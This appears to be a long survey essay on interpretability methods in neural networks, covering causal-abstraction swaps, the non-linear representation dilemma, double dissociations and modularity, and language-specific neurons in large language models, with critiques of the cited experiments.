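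The requirement causes problems even in arithmetic. Because b² doesn't determine b, no algorithm can compute a² + b from a² and b² alone, so the effect of swapping b² depends on what else the algorithm is assumed to carry. The negative result for b² is therefore somewhat less informative than the one for a + b, where the prediction is clear.

For language, researchers often settle for a partial model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the subject's number, which determines whether the verb is singular or plural but not which verb it is. Leaving out the exact word makes the method usable on ordinary sentences, but a prediction with two possible outcomes is a weaker test than one with 113.

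Swapping the output of a circuit found by circuit probing might offer the advantages of both methods, but Lepori and colleagues say this is not currently possible because nobody knows how the circuits in a block combine.

### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

DAS trains its map to produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts, so its results are open to the same doubt as those of a trained mask. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these swaps, doesn't require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this doubt is justified if any reversible map is allowed, because every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The inputs must be countable, each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output, and the network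 must have room for the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because the vector identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table in which each swap produces a vector that the network turns into the required answer. By this standard, the a² − b² model would also count as computing a + b.

The theorem only establishes that such maps exist, but they turned out to be learnable too. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The intermediate variable was the order of the names. With a flexible map (a small reversible neural network), swaps gave the predicted name in essentially every case, even in models with random weights. The two smallest trained models could also be matched to the algorithm, although they can't do the task.

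In another experiment, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. Linear maps were much worse at finding the comparisons within each pair in the third layer than in the first. With flexible maps the layers no longer differed, so the results gave no information about where the network makes those comparisons.

Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because restricting the maps to linear ones assumes something about how networks store variables, but lifting the restriction makes success meaningless. They recommend using linear maps if there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise examining how accuracy trades off against the complexity of the map. In their largest Pythia model, the success of linear maps followed the model's progress on the task fairly closely, while the most flexible maps succeeded from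 the first training step. They think this intuitively favours linear maps but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it is fatal. Putnam and Searle raised the same problem earlier in philosophy, arguing that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms, but they argue that most of them explain nothing, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do with untried inputs. An algorithm stored in a form native to the network might make such predictions possible, which they see as a partial argument for linear maps.

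Some evidence supports their view. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, the maps failed. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out set would not have revealed the failure.

The rotation that Lepori and colleagues trained reached only 1% for a + b and a − b, so it clearly could not fit everything. This is a useful control because it uses the same method, model and task. I would still want to see the same search on a network with random weights.

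### Linear maps can mislead too

The choice of map matters in practice because DAS does well in comparisons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods with four tasks: sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, two-digit arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. One section tests whether a method can locate a given variable, by checking whether interventions on the part of the network the method selects have the effect that the algorithm predicts. DAS performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features, were no better than single neurons.

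The ranking is somewhat expected, because DAS is trained on swaps much like those used to score methods in the benchmark, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about the variable. Mueller and colleagues guard against memorised names by using only new names in the private test set for the name task. But a good score still shows only that a method can control the answer, not necessarily that it has found what the model uses.

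*Parasite Features* shows how the two can differ even with linear maps. Suppose a vector has one entry g for the subject's gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman"), which the model ignores when choosing the verb, and one entry v that makes the verb plural if it is positive. For "the man next to the counter", g = −1 and v = −1. A linear map can describe this vector by g and w = v − 2g, so w = 1. If we copy g = 1 from "the woman" and keep w fixed, v becomes w + 2g = 3, and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the number of the verb, but only because, in this map, changing g while keeping w fixed also changes v.

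Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in the language model Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated entries. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, although a second theorem shows that under stricter conditions they can also mislead. That example is harmless because nobody would believe that gender determines verb number. The carry in addition is a more plausible variable. In 27 + 64 = 91 the units carry a one, and swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should give 81. The benchmark includes this variable, and rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

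Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two directions found with the swap. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after deleting two random directions. The model's accuracy hardly depends on what the swap had seemed to identify, unless other parts of the model compensate for the loss, which Sutter and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

They also mapped how the answer changes across the plane that the two directions span. For the subject's true number, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model writes singular and plural verbs. But inputs with and without a carry lay in the same region, where the intervention changes nothing, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. A successful swap can therefore still need an ablation to support it. Lepori and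 colleagues ran a crude ablation on the a² − b² model, and accuracy collapsed when they erased either square.

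## Are different variables computed by separable parts?

The experiments described so far examined one variable at a time. With two variables, we can ask whether a different part of the network computes each one. When two tasks need the same variable, the network might compute it in one part that serves both tasks, or learn to compute it separately for each task.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, distinguish two properties, separation and reuse, each a matter of degree. A network shows separation (they call it specialisation) to the extent that it uses different weights for different functions. It shows reuse to the extent that it uses the same weights wherever it needs the same function. Reuse would be useful because a single multiplier that computes both a × b and (c + d) × e learns from the data for both expressions and can handle a wider range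 of inputs. Separate weights would allow further training on one function without damaging another.

The test for separation is a double dissociation. For example, removing part A ruins multiplication but leaves addition intact, and removing part B does the reverse. The first result alone wouldn't show separation, because multiplication might be harder, so that any damage of that size would ruin it first. But difficulty can't explain both results.

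### Two tasks with a remainder in common

Lepori and colleagues used circuit probing to study this question in a one-layer transformer trained on two tasks. The input is a task token, three numbers a, b and c from 0 to 112, and a separator token, at which the model predicts the answer. Task 1 requires a mod 29 and b mod 31, and c is random. Task 2 requires a mod 29 and c mod 23, and b is random. The researchers expected the model to reuse one circuit for a mod 29 and to have separate circuits for b mod 31 and c mod 23.

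In the attention block, circuit probing and linear probes both found the two remainders that each task needs, and neither found the third. Nonlinear probes decoded the third remainder as well. Swapping the needed remainders between inputs produced the predicted answer in 93% to 94% of cases. (The swap can't test the irrelevant remainder, because no algorithm for the task contains it.)

They then removed each circuit and, for comparison, used LEACE to erase each variable from the residual stream. The table shows the model's accuracy on both tasks after each intervention.

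| Found using | Variable | Circuit removed: Task 1 | Circuit removed: Task 2 | Variable erased: Task 1 | Variable erased: Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | a mod 29 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Task 1 | b mod 31 | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Task 2 | a mod 29 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Task 2 | c mod 23 | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

A model that computed one remainder correctly and picked the other at random would be right about 3% to 4% of the time, if each value of the missing remainder led to a different answer. Removing the circuit for a mod 29, the remainder both tasks share, reduced accuracy on both to this level, whichever task Lepori and colleagues had used to find the circuit. Removing the circuit for b mod 31 reduced Task 1 to the same level but left 28.1% accuracy on Task 2. Removing the circuit for c mod 23 made the model fail at Task 2 but left 48% accuracy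 on Task 1. These last two results follow the pattern of a double dissociation. Erasure left every accuracy below 5%, so it did not distinguish the shared remainder from the other two.

### How separate are the two circuits?

Each removal preserved only part of the model's ability on the task it was supposed to spare, and the loss was serious. The intact model must be right far more than 48% of the time, because otherwise the swaps could hardly have succeeded in 93% of cases.

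Even this result came from removing only part of each circuit. Lepori and colleagues compared the circuits for b mod 31 and c mod 23 and found them mostly distinct in the matrix that computes queries, keys and values, but almost completely overlapping in the output matrix. They then removed only the weights in the first matrix. This is a sensible test of whether any portion of the circuits is separable, but removing either whole circuit would also have removed most of the output columns that the other one uses. As in the other arithmetic experiments, they report no random removals for comparison.

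The separable weights may retrieve the input numbers rather than compute the remainders. Task 1 needs b and Task 2 needs c, which are at different positions in the input. The weights that Lepori and colleagues removed determine which positions the attention heads attend to and what they copy. The circuit for b mod 31 was concentrated in one head and the circuit for c mod 23 in another, although no head belonged entirely to one variable. A better test would use the same number with two divisors, such as b mod 31 in one task and b mod 23 in the other. If the circuits were still separable, different input positions could not be the reason.

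The overlap in the output matrix may also explain why erasure showed no separation. If the block writes b mod 31 and c mod 23 into the same directions of the residual stream, erasing one deletes the directions that carry the other. The two variables would then be separate in the weights that read the input but use the same directions in the vector the block writes. Or erasure may remove too much, as it seems to have done for a + b in the model trained on a² − b².

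The four accuracies near 3.6% are weaker evidence that the model reuses a mod 29 than they seem, because any severe damage to the block would ruin both tasks. A stronger test would copy the model's representation of a mod 29 from a Task 1 input to a Task 2 input. If Task 2's answer changed as predicted, the model would have to store the remainder in the same form for both tasks.

### Two copies of addition

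Csordás and colleagues found clear separation in arithmetic networks, but little reuse. They masked individual weights rather than neurons because they think several computations can share a neuron. They trained each mask on examples of one function with the ordinary task loss, so the mask keeps weights that are enough to produce correct answers.

In the first experiment, a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that works over several steps, each add or multiply two two-digit numbers modulo 100. Two extra inputs specify the operation. The addition and multiplication masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. This limits what the overlap can show, because even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would be only 26% of those in use.

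With the addition mask applied, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers instead, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that its two operations are more intertwined.

The second experiment tests whether a network reuses the same weights for the same operation. The network receives four numbers and returns a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder would be enough for both. A feedforward network can't send two pairs through one adder at the same time, so Csordás and colleagues gave the network one pair at a time and set the other pair to zero. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

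| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

These double dissociations are much cleaner than the one for b mod 31 and c mod 23, yet the two parts perform the same operation, addition, which the network learned twice. A double dissociation can therefore show that two parts are separate, but not that they do different kinds of work.

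Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. In a standard network, the same weights have to carry information to the right place and transform it. The network would have to learn to bring c and d to its first adder to reuse it, and learning a second adder may be easier.

The circuit probing results fit this rule well. Both tasks take the variable *a* from the same position, and one circuit seems to serve both. The tasks take *b* and *c* from different positions but produce their answers at the same token, and the circuits for *b* and *c* are distinct at the block's input but shared at its output.

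The lack of reuse also occurs in less artificial tasks. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a model must translate into a series of actions. Csordás and colleagues found that LSTMs and transformers had weights specific to certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules govern the other combinations.

### When attention does the routing

A transformer's attention can bring in information from any earlier position, which should make reuse easier. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer to complete sequences such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19" with the sum modulo 59. Each addend is either a number or one of 12 variables. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and one MLP block after the second.

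The training data omitted about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every format. For example, if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The model still answered 99.4% of the omitted cases correctly, which would be surprising if it had learned a separate adder for each format.

Its internal vectors support this. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up information about the variable before it. In the second, the final token finds the numbers assigned to the variables in the sum and adds up their contributions. The MLP therefore receives similar vectors for "3 + 4" and for a sum of variables that stand for 3 and 4. When Exoo and colleagues computed the MLP's input directly from each pair of numbers, skipping the step that finds them, the MLP gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs.

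This is much better evidence of reuse than showing that removing a component ruins both tasks, because it shows that both formats produce the same input to the same block. But the architecture leaves few alternatives to reuse, since the model has only one MLP and a second adder would have to occupy other neurons in it. Training also favoured reuse, because the model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables. The detailed analysis covers one training run, though Exoo and colleagues expect others to give the same result.

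Different operations can share parts too. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on both operations reuse addition circuitry for subtraction, whether or not they started from a model that could already add.

### Subroutines in image and language models

Before developing circuit probing, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick looked for separate parts in larger networks in *Break It Down* (2023). The networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape is inside another and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could solve the task by computing "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning what the combination looks like as a whole.

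They trained a mask for each check and tested it on two kinds of example. In one kind, the odd image shows shapes that touch but are not inside each other, so a network must check "inside" to find it. In the other, it must check "touching". If the checks have separate parts, the circuit for "inside" should do well only on the first kind, and removing it should mainly reduce accuracy on that kind.

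Lepori and colleagues ran this test on two image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, with three pairs of checks formed from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on sentences where a verb must agree with its subject or a pronoun with its antecedent. They trained three networks for each condition and three masks for each check.

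In all 16 cases (two checks for each of eight combinations of network and task), the circuit did significantly better on the check it was trained for. Removing the circuit gave less consistent results. Accuracy on the two kinds of example then differed significantly in 8 of the 16 cases, and for both checks in only two of the eight combinations: "inside" and number in ResNet-50, and pronoun and antecedent in BERT-Small. The significance tests are rough because each condition had only three networks.

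Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. They could still use masks to isolate a circuit that performed one check and not the other, so finding a selective circuit is weak evidence of what training produced. But removing these circuits didn't give the expected pattern. In ResNet-50, accuracy after removal was at chance on everything, and in BERT-Small, removal often lowered accuracy on the check that the circuit didn't perform. Performance after removal is therefore better evidence, because a mask can create a function in the weights it keeps but is less likely to make the other weights perform a different one.

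The comparison still favours the trained networks. For each trained network and check, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 mask settings and chose the one where removing the part selected by the mask produced the largest difference in the predicted direction. They then trained new masks with that setting, which protects against one lucky mask, but the results still come from the setting that made the network look most modular. They reused these settings for the random networks without running a separate search.

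In ResNet-50, removing the circuit for "touching" gave the predicted difference, but removing the circuit for number did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that "touching" has a small, modular circuit and number a more diffuse one, but their data on circuit size fit this poorly. In two of the three networks, the "touching" circuits kept between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while the number circuits kept fewer than 0.7 million. So the network could still tell numbers apart after losing a large "touching" circuit, which is stronger evidence of separation than if the circuit had been small. Removing the small circuits for number may have had little effect because other weights could do the same job.

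Removing a circuit separated the checks more reliably when BERT-Small started from weights pretrained on ordinary text, but pretraining made no difference for images. Some circuits were also tiny. In one pretrained model, the circuit for a subject's grammatical number kept about 8,600 of 12.8 million weights.

### Circuits that contain other circuits

Two functions can overlap without being identical, since one can be a component of the other. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained one transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating or reversing a string. They then trained a mask over the model's neurons for each operation. Each mask replaces the output of every neuron it excludes with that neuron's average output, and is trained to match the full model's predictions while keeping as few neurons as possible.

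Each circuit closely reproduced the model's behaviour on its own operation, and some also worked on other operations. The circuit for repeating a string copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat them. The copying circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it was also part of the other circuits, as we would expect if the other operations use copying as a step.

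Much of the reported overlap between circuits may be chance, at least among the larger circuits. For most pairs, the shared neurons made up 20% to 30% of the two circuits' combined neurons. The largest circuit kept 39% of the network's neurons, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 24%. The circuits for reversing, shifting and swapping overlapped more than random circuits would. Each pair shared about 60% of the smaller circuit's neurons, compared with an expected 39% at most for random circuits.

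Mondorf and colleagues also combined the repeating circuit with the reversing circuit. Neither could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but together they did so with 78% accuracy. They consider this a sign of modularity. But the full model can already perform "echo", and the combined circuit may do better simply because it contains more of that model. A good control would be to test the repeating circuit on "echo" after adding as many random neurons as the reversing circuit adds.

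They did not remove circuits to see which operations survived, so their results are better evidence about reuse than about separation. The values they substituted for the activations of excluded neurons may also carry information about the operation. When they tested the copying circuit on swapping, they set the excluded neurons to their average values from copying, which could have pushed the model towards copying.

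### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of functions. Csordás and colleagues looked for reuse between tasks with separate inputs and outputs, where a network must also learn the routing. The string operations all move symbols from the same input positions to the same output positions. *Break It Down* adds that Csordás and colleagues searched for weights that handle particular groups of SCAN commands, but not for a general "repeat" operation. Weights specific to some combinations could exist alongside a shared mechanism for repetition.

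Whether two variables seem to be computed by separate parts also depends on the size of the parts. In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the circuits for the grammatical number of a subject and of a pronoun's antecedent share few neurons, but the same three attention heads (0, 3 and 7) seem to be the most important for both. Removing whole heads might therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the model has one mechanism for number, while removing neurons might lead them to find two. Selecting neurons also can't separate functions that use the same neurons but different directions in activation space.

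Small overlap between masks is weak evidence of separation, since two searches for the same function may keep different weights. *Break It Down* provides a baseline that the GPT-2 comparison lacked, the overlap between masks for the same check. In one of its networks, these masks overlapped a good deal while masks for different checks overlapped little, so variation between searches alone does not explain the low overlap.

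### Double dissociation without modules

Double dissociations come from neuropsychology, where researchers studied patients with brain damage to infer the components of the mind. One patient might read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "truth", and another might show the opposite. Researchers would naturally infer that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

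Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, challenged this inference with an artificial network that reads both concrete and abstract words. As McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words have more features of meaning in Plaut's network, so they make better use of recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. Abstract words depend more on the feedforward connections. Damage to the feedforward connections therefore impairs the reading of abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections impairs the reading of concrete words more. But both kinds of word use both sets of connections, so although the two sets are distinct parts of the network, neither is a module for concrete or abstract words.

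Measuring accuracy can make two parts look completely specialized when they differ only in degree. Suppose parts A and B both supply evidence for two tasks, and the model answers correctly whenever it has at least 5 units of evidence. Task 1 gets 7 units from A and 3 from B, and task 2 gets 3 from A and 7 from B. Removing A leaves task 1 with 3 units and task 2 with 7, so accuracy falls to zero on task 1 and stays perfect on task 2. Removing B does the reverse. This looks like a perfect double dissociation, even though each part supplies 30% of the evidence for the task that survives its removal.

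In 2017, Jonas and Kording found that removing certain single transistors from a simulated microprocessor stopped one video game but not others, even though those transistors were not specialised for that game.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that random removals harm two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the two losses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 removals, about 23 would hurt the first task by at least 20 points more than the second, and about 23 would do the opposite. Someone could report one of each as a double dissociation, even though the network has no separate parts. This is a particular worry in small networks, where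 a few neurons can matter a great deal.

Experiments on artificial networks can answer these objections better than studies of patients, because researchers can damage the same network as often as they like. They can rule out chance by choosing the part to remove with one set of inputs, testing the removal on another, and comparing the result with many random removals of the same size from the same matrices. For each random removal, they should record the difference in how much performance falls on the two tasks, because measuring only one task doesn't show how unevenly random removals affect the two. Repeating the experiment on networks trained from different starting weights would show whether the separation is typical.

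Plaut's objection calls for a different control, because his two parts do make different contributions. Researchers can remove a growing share of a part and record the log-probability of the right answer on both tasks. If the second task doesn't use the part, its log-probability should stay level. If the second task uses the part less than the first task does, its log-probability should fall from the start, even while accuracy stays high. The two-task transformer shows signs of such dependence, since removing either task's separate circuit reduced the other task's accuracy by about half or more. The LSTM that added two pairs of numbers is a much better candidate for real separation, though accuracies of 99% and 100% don't rule out a small dependence.

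Even a clean separation doesn't show what the parts compute. Cognitive scientist Chater argues that double dissociation can't reliably reveal structure by itself and that researchers have to weigh it with other evidence. In circuit probing, the partition score provides some of that evidence. Lepori and colleagues found the circuits for b mod 31 and c mod 23 by how their outputs grouped, before they knew what removing them would do, so the labels don't depend on the dissociation. There was no such independent evidence in Plaut's network that one set of connections was for concrete words and the other for abstract ones.

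## Do different parts handle different values of one variable?

A network that handles number and tense in separate parts may still handle singular and plural in the same part. Circuit probing can't show whether it does, because it looks for one circuit that groups all the values. The subject-number circuit in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, for example, probably handles both values, since removing it disturbed both singular and plural verbs.

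### Damage and activity

The most direct test is a matrix with one row for each part that researchers remove and one column for each value. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, fill it with

damage(i, j) = loss on value j without part i − loss on value j without a random set of equal size.

If each value has its own part, the diagonal entries are large and the rest are close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues also divide the average diagonal entry by the average off-diagonal entry, which gives one number for the whole matrix.

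A cheaper test removes nothing and only records when a neuron is active. Let p_j be the share of tokens with value j on which the neuron is active, and let q_j be p_j divided by the sum of the p's over all values. The entropy

H = −Σ q_j log q_j

is 0 if the neuron is active for a single value, and log K if it is equally active for all K values.

The two tests can disagree. Here is an invented example with three parts and three languages, where the damage is in nats.

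| Part | Active in English | French | Chinese | Entropy | Damage to English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.39 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.39 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

All three parts have the same low entropy (the maximum is 1.10), and C looks like a part for Chinese, but removing C harms every language equally. This can happen because a neuron usually counts as active only when its value is above zero. For example, C's value might typically be +1 in Chinese and −1 in English and French, and later blocks might rely on it in all three. Removing C by setting it to zero would then change its value by 1 in every language.

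The ratio of averages for this matrix is 5.5, which makes the matrix look selective even though one row in three is flat. Reading the rows one at a time is safer.

### Depending on one variable

"Modularity" has yet another meaning in research on disentangled representations, where separate dimensions of a vector are supposed to describe separate properties of the input. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call a dimension modular if it carries information about at most one property, or factor. Let m_f be the mutual information between the dimension and factor f, θ the largest of these values, and N the number of factors. The score of a dimension is

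1 − Σ_f (m_f − t_f)² / (θ²(N − 1)),

where t_f is θ for the factor with the largest value and 0 for the others. A dimension with 1 bit about number, half a bit about tense and nothing about person scores 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The score of the whole vector is the average over its dimensions.

This score doesn't measure whether different parts handle different values. A vector with a separate entry for each of seven languages scores 1, and so does a single entry that stores the language as a number from 1 to 7, provided nothing else affects them. Part C in the table would also score 1 under the same condition. Ridgeway and Mozer compute a second score, explicitness, for each value of each factor, but its classifier takes the entire vector as input, so explicitness measures how easily one can decode a value, not where the network handles it.

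### Neurons for languages

In the best-studied case, the variable is the language of a text. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran the language models LLaMA-2 and BLOOM on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles per language and computed the entropy of every MLP neuron. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. To count as specific to a language, a neuron also had to be active on a large share of that language's tokens (51.5% in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2). Most of the language-specific neurons were in the first and last few layers.

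Setting a language's neurons to zero mainly raised the model's perplexity on that language. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Tang and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible. The effects on free-form answers were less specific to one language. To measure them, they removed either one language's neurons or random neurons from the largest LLaMA-2, then had GPT-4 rate its answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points lower each rating was after removing a language's neurons than after removing random ones.

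| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

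Each language suffers most from losing its own neurons, but the average harm is only 2.2 times as large as when another language's neurons are removed. Removing the Spanish neurons harms French more than Spanish, and removing the Vietnamese neurons harms three other languages more than Vietnamese. Some of this harm to other languages arises because the entropy method allows the sets of neurons to overlap. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, the method counts a neuron as specific to several languages if it is active in all of them and its entropy is low. The counts for the seven languages that Tang and colleagues studied add up to about 34,500, but they include only about 23,000 different neurons.

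The neurons influence which language the model writes in. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the model answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%.

### Writing a language and understanding it

The model may not need these neurons to understand a language, even though they influence which language it outputs. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) removed low-entropy neurons from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and gave it multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. No score fell by more than 1.2 points, and removing the Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 38.3%.

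They then chose neurons by tracing each prediction back through the network and estimating how much every neuron contributed to it. Removing these neurons did much more damage.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Le and Li call the neurons language-selective but not exclusive, which seems to overstate their selectivity. The English set harmed all three languages, and the Chinese set harmed Chinese less than a random set of equal size did (which left 31.7%). Only the Vietnamese set clearly harmed its own language most, and English still lost more than ten points.

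Their summary score makes the sets look more selective than they are. It is the harmonic mean of two ratios. The first is the damage to the target language divided by the sum of that damage and the largest damage to any other language. The second is the damage to the target language divided by that language's original score. The Vietnamese set gets 0.58 and 0.40, so its overall score is 0.47. But an unselective set, whose removal reduced every language's score from 40% to zero, would get 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.67.

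Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*) found neurons like this by looking for ones that are highly active on four kinds of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, out of more than a million, whose removal reduced accuracy to zero on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. Removing 90 random neurons changed little. If we treat each of the four abilities in turn as the target, these neurons score between 0.56 and 0.69, higher than any set that Le and Li found.

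### A nearly diagonal matrix

Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the 0.1% of neurons that are most active overall. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. For each kind, they picked the 2% of neurons with the largest share of their total activity on it. They measured activity by absolute value, so large negative values counted too.

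The resulting matrices are almost diagonal. Removing a set raised the loss on its own kind of text by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, while the average effect on other kinds was at most 0.06 nats in either direction. The largest entry is 8.58 nats, for Chinese in Mistral-7B, which makes the correct next token about 5,000 times less probable. The same removal raised the loss on English by 0.013 nats. The off-diagonal entries are better evidence here than the random control, because they show that the same neurons hardly matter for other text.

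By contrast, they found no clear diagonal for four groups of school subjects. A linear probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy, but no neuron had more than 60% of its activity on one subject. Removing the neurons for elementary science damaged performance on all the subjects, much like part C in the example. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training text separates at the level of tokens, as it does for Chinese and English but not for biology and physics.

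I think the explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it separately from the choice of measure, because they measured languages by the loss on running text and subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Le and Li's multiple-choice tests gave untidy matrices for languages as well. Measuring the loss on running text about biology and physics would make the results for subjects comparable to those for languages.

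A diagonal matrix also shows effects only for the columns it includes. When Armstrong and colleagues tested the same sets of neurons on school mathematics problems written in English, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons had a smaller effect in all three models. The "code" neurons evidently also contribute to solving mathematics problems.

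The result also depends on how the neurons are chosen. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested Chinese and English in 17 models. When results for both languages were combined, removing the neurons with the largest estimated effect on one language's loss hurt that language more than the other in every model. Choosing neurons by activation strength instead changed which language looked separable and how cleanly it separated.

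Counting only positive activations can miss most of the relevant neurons. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), 63% to 72% of the neurons selective for English had a negative average activation in English text. The neurons with positive averages helped the model produce English, while those with negative averages helped it switch from English to another language.

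### Image classes and word senses

For an image classifier, the values are the classes. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on networks that sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They trained one mask on all the data and ten others on data that each left out one class. If the full mask keeps a weight but the mask trained without airplanes removes it, that weight may be used only for airplanes. They kept the full mask on the output layer because that layer has a separate output for every class, which would have made the result trivial.

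In a small network, removing the weights for one class reduced accuracy on that class by 40% to 60%, while the other classes lost little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop approached 100% for some classes. Without the airplane weights, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which often share their blue background. Removing the weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, depended more on class-specific weights.

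These drops may overstate how much each class depends on weights of its own. When a mask is trained without airplanes, "airplane" is never the right answer, so making that answer less likely lowers the loss. Training may therefore remove weights because they lead the network to mistake other images for airplanes, including weights that other classes could share. One could check this by removing the same weights and retraining only the output layer on all ten classes. If airplanes remain hard to recognise, the removed weights held information that the rest of the network lacks.

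Word meanings show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined 53 ambiguous words in GPT-2, such as "match" and "light". Setting the neurons selective for one sense to their average activation raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Doing the same to an equal number of unselective neurons had little effect on either. Taken alone, this result would also fit a model that marks only one sense and treats the other as the default, as Pythia-70M may do with plural and singular.

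### Experts

Some language models are built with separate parts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Nobody assigns the experts a subject, despite the name.

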